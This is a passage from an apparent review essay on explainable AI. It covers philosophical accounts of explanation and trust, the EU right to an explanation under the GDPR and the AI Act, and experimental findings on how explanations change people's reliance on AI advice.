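A more general problem with looking outward is that several regularities in the world may fit the same outputs. When the bank's approved applicants happened to be exactly the homeowners, comparing the decisions with the world would have shown that homeowners get loans, although the model had no information about homes. Finding out which regularity the model relies on requires experimenting on it or looking inside it. An applicant may only need to hear about the world, but whoever writes the explanation still needs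 a faithful account of the model.

### The limits Zednik concedes

A heatmap answers a why-question only if people can recognize what it highlights. When a network reads a handwritten 2, the highlighted pixels form the shape of a 2, so anyone can see why it did not answer 7. But machine learning is useful partly because it finds subtle patterns that people have no names for. For these patterns, Zednik suggests LIME or a similar method, and accepts that such approximations may oversimplify or misrepresent the model.

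Probes are limited in a different way, because researchers must already have a hypothesis about what the network might be doing. Hupkes and colleagues had thought of two strategies, so they could test whether their network worked out the brackets first or kept a running total. If the network had used a strategy nobody had thought of, the probes would not have identified it.

Zednik considers whether explanations need recognisable features. Many cognitive scientists now describe the brain with mathematical models whose parts do not stand for anything in particular, and can still use them to predict and intervene. Engineers might come to explain AI in the same way. But a refused loan applicant could not follow such an explanation, and Zednik thinks it is important that people know why their applications fail. Society might then have to rely on other safeguards, such as an expert witness who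 testifies in court about what the model did.

This is a large concession, because an applicant who relies on an expert witness does not get an answer they can understand. They have the expert's word that the decision was lawful or unlawful, and whether that is good enough depends on the expert and the court.

### Does the framework leave out values?

Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, argues that Zednik's framework covers what people need to know but leaves out social and moral values, and that its six roles omit ethicists, policy-makers and social scientists, who also have reason to assess AI decisions.

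The main example is Nora, a competent candidate whom a hiring algorithm rejects. Researchers usually try to explain such a result by identifying which of the candidate's features affected it. Kasirzadeh points out that the result also depended on earlier choices about which training data to use, which facts about a person to measure and which quantity the algorithm would optimise. Nora may have overcome very difficult circumstances, which many people would consider relevant to the job, but the algorithm could not take this into account if nobody had found a way to measure it.

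The choice of what to predict can do particular harm. Kasirzadeh cites a study of a system that allocated extra healthcare. Its designers used predicted healthcare costs as a measure of how much patients would benefit, which led to worse decisions for Black patients.

Zednik's four questions do not cover such choices well. In Marr's sense, a model's behaviour is appropriate if it matches a regularity in the world, even an unjust one. Suppose women leave a certain company sooner than men because their managers treat them badly. A model that predicted how long Nora would stay, and lowered its estimate because she is a woman, would match that regularity. The why-question would then have a good answer, but the model would still discriminate. Similarly, one true reason the loan applicant was refused is that the bank set its threshold above 0.5, and none of the four questions covers why the bank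 did so.

Another part of the criticism is less convincing. Kasirzadeh says that Nora's being a woman would not be a good explanation for her rejection, even if it were the true one, because gender should play no role in such a decision. But it seems to be an excellent explanation of a bad decision, and Nora needs to hear it if she is going to challenge the company. If people judged explanations by whether their reasons were acceptable, companies would have a motive to give acceptable reasons instead of the real ones.

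The complaint about missing roles depends partly on how the roles are defined. Tomsett and colleagues count regulators, lawyers and tribunal members as examiners, and a policy-maker who investigates a particular system could be one too. The examiner role does not fit someone who asks whether any algorithm should make hiring decisions. Kasirzadeh adds a group of "normativity thinkers" for such people.

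### Do people in the same role need the same explanation?

Zednik notes that two people with the same role may differ in training, background knowledge and preferences, but sets these differences aside. Other researchers think they are too important to ignore. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues that roles are too coarse a category and that researchers treat them as fixed. An auditor may want the same detail about single cases as a developer but lack the developer's expertise. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, studied people who work on interpretability in industry and found that their tasks changed between planning a model, building it and putting it to use.

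Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, propose starting from purposes instead of roles. In everyday life, Mo understands his fridge if he can keep food fresh in it. When it breaks, he says he doesn't understand it, because his purpose is now to repair it. His role as its owner and his knowledge of it are the same as before.

In their view, understanding something means being able to draw the right conclusions about it, and the purpose determines which conclusions matter. A system is explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience the information it needs to draw those conclusions. Anyone who claims that a system is explainable should therefore say to whom and for what purpose.

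They test this on a model that a military hospital in Beijing used to predict whether patients with brain injuries would recover consciousness within a year. It was right for 88% of the patients in a separate test group, some of them from another hospital. Its developers called it interpretable, and it was about as simple as such models get, a linear function of nine inputs drawn from clinical facts and measures of activity in known brain regions.

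For a neuroscientist doing further research, Nyrup and Robinson agree. The scientist can see what each input contributes and compare it with earlier studies.

A physician deciding whether to introduce the model at a new hospital needs to know whether the same correlations will hold there. Childhood poverty, depression and antidepressants can all affect activity in one of the brain networks that the model relies on, and they may be more common among the new patients. Nobody knows enough about the brain to say whether this would make the predictions unreliable, so the physician can understand the formula completely and still not know whether to use it.

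At the bedside, the same physician has to combine the prediction with other evidence. Suppose the odds of recovery are even, and the model's prediction and a blood test would each triple them if considered alone. If the two are independent, the odds rise to nine to one, or 90%. If the blood test only detects a by-product of the brain activity that the model has already measured, the odds stay at three to one, or 75%. The physician cannot tell from the model's formula which case applies.

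These examples are strong evidence that a person's role alone does not determine what they need to know. They also fit Zednik's account better than Nyrup and Robinson suggest. The case of the new hospital raises a why-question, because the physician wants to know whether the regularity the model learned also exists there. But the answer lies in neuroscience, and analysing the model cannot supply it. The blood test is harder to fit into the account, because the physician is asking how two pieces of evidence are related, and only one comes from the model.

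People sometimes need less explanation than their role suggests. Nyrup and Robinson describe a hospital that used a model to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The clinicians were not interested in what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the treatment would be the same. They did want to know which data the model used, how its developers had validated it, and what kinds of decisions it was for.

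One objection is that purposes are too easy to choose. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a family who believe in astrology asking why an AI predicts that a relative will not wake from a coma. If the only purpose were to help the family tell a coherent story about the illness, the position of the stars could count as a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but reply that accuracy is nearly always also a purpose, and that a doctor who ignored it would be acting wrongly. They think it is better to argue openly about which purposes matter than to hide the argument in a definition of "explanation".

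The reply works if people can openly argue about what an explanation is for. But a bank that explains a refusal can decide for itself that the purpose is to reassure the customer or reduce complaints, and the customer may never know. Someone other than the bank has to set the purpose, and in Europe the law partly does.

### What a refused applicant can demand in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 lets a person contest certain fully automated decisions about them, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. Zednik suggested that if it did, "logic" should mean the regularities the model had learned.

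In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in the case of the Austrian phone customer that people in this position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, 2025). The court said the main purpose of that right is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision.

The facts of the case show why such a right needs to be enforced. The credit assessor, Dun & Bradstreet, told the customer that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good, even though the assessment it gave the phone company had led to the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained itself properly. Dun & Bradstreet provided nothing more, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing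 the ruling decided that it had done enough.

An expert appointed by another Austrian court thought the customer should receive her data, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. To let her check this, the company would also have to give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year.

The CJEU, by contrast, said that a formula or a description of every step would not be concise and intelligible, but that a statement of how far different data would have changed the result might be. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the customer's data, and the company cannot refuse to give it because the system is complicated. If the score the customer had received differed from the real one, the company would have to explain the difference too.

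In Zednik's terms, the explanation the customer can demand is closest to an answer about what the system does, expressed in facts about her life rather than program variables. The court does not require the company to tell her how the system works internally or where it runs. Zednik would count much of this explanation as an answer to why, since it identifies the features of the world that led to the result. But a full answer to why would also show that those features predict unpaid bills, which the judgment does not oblige the company to do. A lender could therefore give a refused applicant a legally adequate explanation of a model that had learned a false or outdated pattern, though the applicant would at least know what to contest.

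The words "actually applied" seem to require companies to give a faithful explanation, so a surrogate that gave plausible but wrong reasons for a refusal would not be enough. The court did not discuss particular methods, and the applicant will usually have no way to check whether the explanation is faithful.

An authority or a court may be able to examine details that the applicant may never receive. Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a fuller answer would reveal trade secrets, and Austrian law generally denied people access in such cases. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that wants to protect a secret must disclose the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

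This right covers only decisions that are fully automated and have serious effects. A lender cannot avoid it just by buying the score from another company. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's summary, notes that in 2023 the court treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. But the right may not apply if a bank employee actually weighs the score against other evidence.

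### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, partly fills this gap. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, even if a person makes the final decision. Anyone the decision significantly affects who thinks it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

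Zednik does not describe this kind of explanation. Zednik's four questions are all about the system, whereas Article 86 also covers what the executor did with the system's output. For the refused applicant, the main elements of the decision would presumably include the bank's threshold of 0.55, which an explanation of the score alone would leave out.

The right in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, but an applicant will probably struggle to enforce it before December 2027. The article covers only high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026, left the article and its starting date unchanged but postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify stand-alone systems such as credit scoring as high-risk.

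Some applicants may have to wait even longer. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendments, the Act will apply to a high-risk system already in use before the new date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but private lenders have no such deadline. A bank that kept its old scoring system could therefore go on refusing people without owing them an explanation under Article 86.

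## What do people do differently when shown an explanation?

Researchers use experiments to test whether an explanation changes what people do. In most of these experiments, they give people a task and advice from an AI, show some of them an explanation of the advice as well, and compare the groups. The results are hard to compare across experiments, partly because researchers have used four different outcomes to judge success.

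### Four outcomes that can come apart

Suppose a bank clerk sees the loan model's score and then decides whether to lend.

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | What it would mean for the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling of understanding | People rate how well they understand the system | The clerk feels sure why the applicant scored 0.5 |
| Predicting the model | People guess the output before they see it | The clerk can say that a longer history would raise the score to 0.9 |
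| Reported trust | People rate how far they trust the system | The clerk calls the model reliable |
| Appropriate reliance | Researchers compare people's decisions with the right answers | The clerk follows the score when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong |

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, point out that people often trust systems that do not deserve it, and may distrust ones that do. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Many XAI researchers have assumed that explanations increase trust and that this is good.

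The first assumption has some support. Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a moderate positive correlation between the two. But extra trust helps only when the advice is right. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *a* the share of right advice that a person accepts, and *b* the share of wrong advice that they accept. For yes/no decisions, the person's accuracy is

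$$p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

If an explanation merely makes the advice more persuasive, so that *a* and *b* both rise by *d*, accuracy changes by

$$p\,d - (1-p)\,d = (2p-1)\,d$$

With an AI that is right 84% of the time, a 10-point rise in how often people accept its advice raises their accuracy by 6.8 points, even though they are no better at telling right advice from wrong. If the AI is right only 40% of the time for some group of applicants, the same rise lowers accuracy by 2 points. An experiment with a very accurate AI can therefore make explanations look useful when they only lead people to accept more of its advice.

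Explanations can also raise people's trust and sense of understanding without any sign that people know more. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at XAI visualisations with and without a text explanation by a language model. The text raised their ratings of their own understanding (by 0.47 standard deviations) and of their trust (by 0.39). Nearly all of the rise in trust went along with the rise in felt understanding. Both measures are self-reported, so a misleading but well-written text might have produced the same result.

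Trust can also fall without a clear change in behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that shows the evidence for each claim in a language model's answers about research papers. Its 26 participants trusted the model 0.44 standard deviations less when they used the tool, but their reliance on the model did not change significantly. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a small change.

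Few researchers measure enough outcomes to notice such gaps. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review of research with clinicians, found only five studies that measured attitudes, decisions and performance together.

### Do people catch the mistakes of a model they can read?

Rudin wants people to use models they can read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people make better use of such models. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions. The model used either two of these facts (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and only some participants could see its weights.

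People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. Those who could see all eight weights did worse than even the people who saw none.

Being able to predict the model did not change how closely people followed it. On ordinary apartments, people with the simple, visible model followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs. The model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better on average by copying it. In the first experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the simple, visible model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not follow it more closely.

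The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The most surprising result was that people who saw the model's weights corrected this price less than people who did not, even though seeing the bathroom weight should make the error easier to spot. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

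In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment themselves before they learned about the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then measured how far each person moved towards its prediction:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here *u*₁ is the person's first estimate, *u*₂ the final one and *m* the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. People again gave the simple, visible model no more weight than the complex black box. This time, though, people who saw the model's weights were as good as everyone else at correcting its predictions for the unusual apartments.

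Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself, and that pricing it first had made them look at it properly. They tested this in their fourth experiment by warning some participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants who saw the weights once again did worse than those who didn't if they weren't warned, but there was no significant difference among those who were.

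This is good evidence that showing people a model's workings can stop them noticing something odd about a case. It is weaker evidence against readable models in general, because it comes from one pricing model and a few strange apartments, most of them invented. The researchers had also found those apartments by reading the model's weights, so readability did help people who had time to study the model and look for its failures, though it didn't help people price apartments.

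### Do explanations make a person and an AI better together?

If people caught an AI's mistakes and the AI caught theirs, the two together would be more accurate than either alone. Researchers call this complementary performance, or synergy. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier researchers had reported that explanations improved people's decisions, but the AI alone would have done better still. In their own experiments, they made the people and the AI roughly equal in skill, so that neither could succeed just by copying the other. The table compares one of their results with three of the earlier ones.

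| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting someone's income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Judging beer reviews (Bansal and colleagues) | 82% | 84% | 88% |

Researchers recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school entrance test. The key comparison was between workers who were shown explanations and workers who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. For the reviews, the explanations were words highlighted by LIME or passages that a researcher had picked out. For the logic questions, they were short arguments based on a test-preparation book.

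People and AI together were more accurate than either alone on all three tasks, but explanations did not improve their overall accuracy. On beer reviews, people who saw only the confidence score were right 89% of the time, slightly more often than those who also saw LIME's highlights. Explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and logic questions, but on book reviews, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5%, possibly because most people found those mistakes easy to see.

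Bansal and colleagues also tried showing an argument for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed less often with the answers the AI was unsure about, but they were not significantly more accurate overall. Doubting the advice is not enough if a person doesn't know the right answer. People still liked the researcher's version of these explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw it called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score.

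Later evidence mostly supports the finding that explanations add little. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of classification tasks. People who had an AI with explanations did better than people who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who had the same kind of AI without explanations by only 0.09 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). In the beer task, where people's scores had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would be less than half a percentage point.

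Even this may be too high. The gain was 0.28 in the studies Haag judged most prone to bias, but in the most careful ones it was 0.05, which is not significantly different from zero. The type of explanation, whether feature scores, counterfactuals or similar cases, also made no significant difference.

The success of Bansal and colleagues' teams is not typical, perhaps because they chose tasks on which people and AI were equally good. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Those experiments mostly predate generative AI, but Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI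 did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that AI helped people more in experiments where it gave an explanation. This does not contradict Haag, because Haag compared people with and without explanations within the same experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments that differ in many other ways, and they call the analysis exploratory. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction for *AutoAnalysis*, and its human authors checked only 30 papers at each stage.

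The AI's accuracy seems to matter far more than the explanation. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) found that the AI's accuracy was the best predictor of people's accuracy. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of experiments with heatmaps, similarly found that results depended strongly on the AI's accuracy and surprisingly little on anything about the explanation.

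### Fluent explanations from language models

Highlighted words are a rather poor form of explanation. Experiments from 2026 give little support for the idea that people do better with fluent explanations written by a language model.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants relied more on an AI's predictions when a language model explained them, but their accuracy hardly changed. Much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling good predictions from bad ones. This last finding is exploratory, but it agrees with what Bansal and colleagues found on two of their tasks.

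*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a better result. It tested advice from an AI that combined several kinds of data, presented either as a single recommendation or broken down by kind of data. Explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with the single recommendation and by 3.8 points with the breakdown. However, people corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The improvement must have come from people accepting more of the right advice, which helps when the AI is usually right but doesn't protect people when the AI is wrong.

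Links to sources help only the readers who open them to check an answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) summarises experiments in which access to sources may have helped people identify wrong answers, but citations could also increase trust when the sources barely supported the claim.

### When an explanation makes the answer easy to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that many experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, someone who has to read an argument about a logic question may as well answer the question. They predicted that explanations would reduce over-reliance if the task was hard and the explanation was easy to check.

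The 731 online participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, that route passed through a wall.

1. In small mazes (10 × 10 squares), the drawn route made no difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In medium ones (25 × 25), any reduction was too uncertain to count. In large ones (50 × 50), people who saw the route accepted clearly fewer wrong suggestions. The estimated reductions were 0.16, 0.92 and 1.74 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, and only the last was reliably above zero.
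2. Other participants got the route in words ("left, up, right, up ..."). They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw it drawn, and about as many as people who had no explanation.
3. When the part of the route beyond the wall was bright blue, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw this version.
4. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent.

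So over-reliance is not inevitable, and people seem to check an AI when checking takes little effort or the answer matters to them. But the route drawn through the maze is an unusual explanation, because people can prove the exit is right by following the route without hitting a wall, even if they don't know how the AI found it. LIME's weights for a loan decision don't offer such proof, because they could all be correct even if the model's estimate of the applicant's chance of repaying was badly wrong.

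Some explanations in lending help applicants check an input to the model, though not its prediction. For example, an applicant who is told that their credit history is too short can look for an account that the bank missed.

People who cannot check an AI's answers directly may still be able to learn, from experience, when it tends to be wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis. People and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone in studies that gave explanations and afterwards told participants the right answer, and worse in studies that gave explanations without this feedback.

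This pattern is promising, but it comes from comparing different studies. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every case whether they had been right. Their teams of people and AI outperformed either one alone, as the pattern would predict, but participants who got the same feedback without explanations did just as well. At least in that experiment, people did not need explanations to learn from feedback.

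### Doctors and other clinicians

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a later version of the review of research with clinicians, found that wrong advice from an AI made clinicians' decisions substantially worse and that they often could not tell it from right advice. This happened even though clinicians know far more about their task than online workers know about apartment prices. More experienced clinicians trusted AI less as a group, which makes sense because they have less to gain from it.

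The review's findings on explanations are mixed, but more encouraging than most results with online workers. Explanations often increased clinicians' trust in accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, but occasionally made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, describes an experiment that deliberately gave clinicians both right and wrong recommendations. Those who saw explanations were better overall at accepting the right recommendations and rejecting the wrong ones.

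*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* gives the most favourable figures. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of 33 assessments, and diagnostic performance improved in 23 of 34 studies. But most of these studies compared clinicians' accuracy before and after they got help, or measured how often they agreed with the AI. In one, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% when clinicians used an AI that included heatmaps. A comparison like this cannot show whether the heatmaps helped, because the clinicians also got the AI's diagnosis. Haag's figures of 0.52 and 0.09 show how much the comparison group can matter.

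*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) avoids this problem by showing people the prediction first and then the explanation, so the effect of each is visible.

Counting how often clinicians agree with an AI can also be misleading, because a doctor who would have reached the same diagnosis anyway agrees with the AI without relying on it. Campagner et al. (2026) examined about 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians in four medical studies. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the appropriateness of clinicians' reliance on it varied.

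### Why do explanations have these effects?

One of several proposed mechanisms is that people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. They would then accept more of its advice, right or wrong, and the content of the explanation would hardly matter. The results for beer reviews and logic questions fit this, as does people's extra reliance on wrong predictions when a language model explained them.

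In the maze study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people who got the route in words accepted no more wrong suggestions than people who got no explanation. This counts against the idea that the mere presence of an explanation makes people accept more of an AI's mistakes. The evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because a long string of directions is hardly persuasive, and the researchers had deliberately removed things known to affect trust, such as a human-sounding name for the AI. A confident paragraph from a chatbot might well have led people to accept more wrong suggestions.

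Another proposal is that explanations take effort to use, but this covers two different problems. In the maze experiments, people seem to have skipped the written directions because following them was too much work, while in the apartment experiments they seem to have paid attention to the weights and missed the extra bathrooms. A simpler explanation or a bigger reward should help with the first problem, and a warning about the unusual apartment solved the second.

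Forcing people to think harder has had mixed results. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with measures such as making people wait before seeing the AI's explanation. These measures made people rely less on wrong advice, but also less on right advice. People performed best in the versions they liked and trusted least, which is a good reason not to judge explanations by how much people trust them.

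The idea that explanations help when they let people check an answer has the most direct support, though only from maze tasks. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied how easy checking was, and over-reliance changed as they had predicted. The idea also explains many of the failures, since neither highlighted words nor a well-written argument for a wrong answer makes the error easy to see.

Explanations may also help people in ways other than letting them verify the AI's answer. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* studied people without medical training who read radiology reports. When their first answer and the AI's were both wrong, some switched to the right answer after seeing the AI's explanation. They may have checked the explanation and found a fault in it, or it may just have made them think again.

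### From online workers to doctors and loan applicants

The three best-known experiments all used online workers, who earned a few dollars for tasks that had no consequences for anyone. *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice?* (2026) reviews recent research on reliance and argues that it largely fails to reproduce realistic decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that online workers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants did.

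It is unclear which way this biases the results. A doctor has much more at stake than 50 cents and, if the maze results carry over, should check more carefully. But the doctor may also have a full waiting room, and so less time to check. A twenty-minute experiment also cannot show whether people stop reading explanations after the first few hundred.

*Exploring the impact of explainable AI* gives loan repayment as an example of a task with an objectively right answer, but that answer arrives years later and only for people who got the loan. A clerk can eventually learn that the model was wrong to recommend an applicant. If the clerk follows a mistaken refusal, though, nobody finds out that the applicant would have repaid, so the clerk can't learn from experience to distrust similar refusals.

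The experiments on apartments, beer reviews and mazes also study people in the clerk's position, who receive advice and can ignore it. They don't measure whether explanations help a refused applicant, who isn't deciding whether to rely on the model because the bank has already relied on it. To measure that, researchers would have to give some applicants a wrong reason or a wrong record and see how many notice and challenge it.

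## Can people have good reason to trust an AI they do not understand?

Experiments can show whether people rely on an AI's advice, but not whether they have good reason to trust it. Von Eschenbach distinguishes reliance from trust. Customers who rely on a barista to make the right drink need only evidence that the barista is competent. Trust makes a person vulnerable, because the trusted party could take advantage of them. Someone whose trust is broken feels betrayed as well as disappointed.

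People also rely on things they distrust. In a 2020 survey that von Eschenbach cites, fewer than half of respondents in the United States, Britain, Germany and several other countries trusted AI, although its use kept rising.

### Why competence is not enough

On von Eschenbach's definition, person A trusts B to do something only if A has good reason to believe two things:

1. B is competent to do it.
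2. B would act on A's behalf.

If a broker knows that an investor cares deeply about climate change but puts the investor's money into coal power plants, the investor could justifiably feel betrayed, even if the broker is competent, steals nothing and earns a good return. The second condition explains why. How and why the broker acted matters as well as the result, and the investor needs some insight into how the broker works to judge that in advance. This is why von Eschenbach calls transparency necessary for trust.

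An accurate AI meets only the first condition. A tool that predicts reoffending well might still treat black and white defendants unequally, and courts have a duty to be impartial as well as accurate.

The broker example is harder to apply to lending. A broker works for the investor, whereas a bank works for itself, and the loan applicant knows this. The applicant can expect the bank to use correct records and obey the law, but not to put the applicant's interests first. For a lender, "acting on A's behalf" has to mean something weaker, such as respecting the applicant's rights.

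### Why seeing the mechanism would not be enough

Von Eschenbach concludes that full knowledge of a network's calculations would not justify trusting it. People don't decide whether to trust a doctor by studying the doctor's brain either. Patients want to know that the doctor is competent and recommends a treatment because it is best for them. They don't need to learn the biology of the disease, which could take years. Similarly, a person needs the reasons for an AI's particular decision rather than an account of the whole model.

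Post-hoc explanations might give people good reason to trust an AI they do not understand, but von Eschenbach worries that a surrogate model may justify trust only in the surrogate. If a bank shows an applicant a short decision tree that treats people fairly, the applicant has reason to trust the tree, but the bank's decisions come from a neural network.

A system can also point to a source that the user already trusts, as a search tool does when it links to a reliable page. The user then trusts the page, and trusts the tool only by association. A network that finds new patterns in medical records may have no such source to point to.

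Most people therefore ask an expert. Von Eschenbach acknowledges that they cannot independently justify the expert's judgment and accept it in place of their own. The same is true when a group of experts tests a device and recommends it. A patient could follow the recommendation and still be sceptical about the device.

It may seem that the expert could just explain. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, use a mathematical model to show how this can fail even when both sides are honest and able. The explainer knows *N*ᴿ concepts, of which the listener shares *N*ᴷ. The explainer tries one concept after another until one turns out to be familiar, and then builds a bridge from it to the new idea. If every concept connects to every other, the expected number of attempts is

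$$E(T) = \frac{N_R}{N_K + 1}$$

If four of 100 concepts are shared, finding one takes about 20 attempts on average, and if only one is shared, it takes about 50. Every attempt takes time, and every failure makes it seem less likely that any shared concept exists. The explainer and the listener may reasonably give up before they find one, and the listener must then trust the conclusion or do without it.

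The model helps explain why people fall back on trust, but it does not establish whether the expert deserves it. Truong and colleagues consider trust an inferior substitute, since a person who merely trusts a conclusion cannot adapt it to a new case. They also warn that a language model could gain people's trust with a fluent but false explanation, and that they might then ask it for fewer explanations.

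### Trusting a system of people and tools

Von Eschenbach proposes asking people to trust a socio-technical system, meaning a combination of people, institutions and technology that work together, rather than the AI alone. In a hospital that uses AI to diagnose cancer, the system includes the patient, the doctor, technicians, administrators, insurers, the AI's designers and the AI. The patient does not need to understand the AI, because they trust the doctor, who trusts the technician, who can presumably understand explanations of the AI's decisions.

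Others deny that anyone can trust a machine. Von Eschenbach attributes to the philosopher Joseph Pitt the view that trust exists only between moral agents, and that the right question is therefore whether to trust the people who design and use the machine. The broker example supports this view, because a loan model has no loyalty to break and so cannot betray a client as a broker can. Talk of trusting the model could also distract from the bank's responsibility.

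Von Eschenbach replies that the line between tools and agents is becoming less clear, and that people are increasingly vulnerable to AI. Neither point shows that a diagnostic network can act for a patient's sake. In practice, though, both views lead us to examine much the same people. Considering the whole system has the advantage of taking the tool's quality into account, which matters because well-meaning staff can do harm with a faulty tool.

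### Does this resolve the conflict over transparency?

Von Eschenbach holds that trust requires transparency, but also that a patient can trust a system whose AI is opaque to them. The two claims are compatible if each person needs insight only into whatever they trust directly. The patient needs to understand the doctor's reasons, and the technician needs to understand why the AI produced its output. Since opacity is relative to a person, the same AI can be opaque to the patient and clear enough to the technician.

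This works only if someone at the end of the chain does understand the AI. Von Eschenbach says that the technician "presumably" can, but also that a deep network may never be transparent to anyone, even experts. A technician who cannot understand it most likely relies on its past results. The patient's trust would then rest on a track record, which von Eschenbach considers insufficient.

The technician may not need to understand much. For example, learning that the wolf classifier relied on snow was reason enough to reject it. But reasons to accept a system are harder to get than reasons to reject one, and they depend on how faithful the explanation is.

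Each person in the chain of trust also adds a chance of error. If the doctor, the technician and the developer each vouch correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time (0.9³). Von Eschenbach leaves open how far trust can pass from one person to the next.

A shared purpose, in this case treating disease efficiently and effectively, is supposed to hold the system together. Even hospital care may lack that shared purpose, because an insurer may prefer the cheaper treatment. A bank and an applicant it has refused have no such common purpose.

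### What entitles people to trust the experts?

According to von Eschenbach, a patient judges the doctor's expertise and reliability, and whether the doctor acts on the patient's behalf. Patients can judge some of this from how the doctor treats them, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the doctor is a good judge of AI. Clinicians often cannot tell an AI's wrong advice from its right advice, so even an excellent doctor can be wrong to vouch for the tool.

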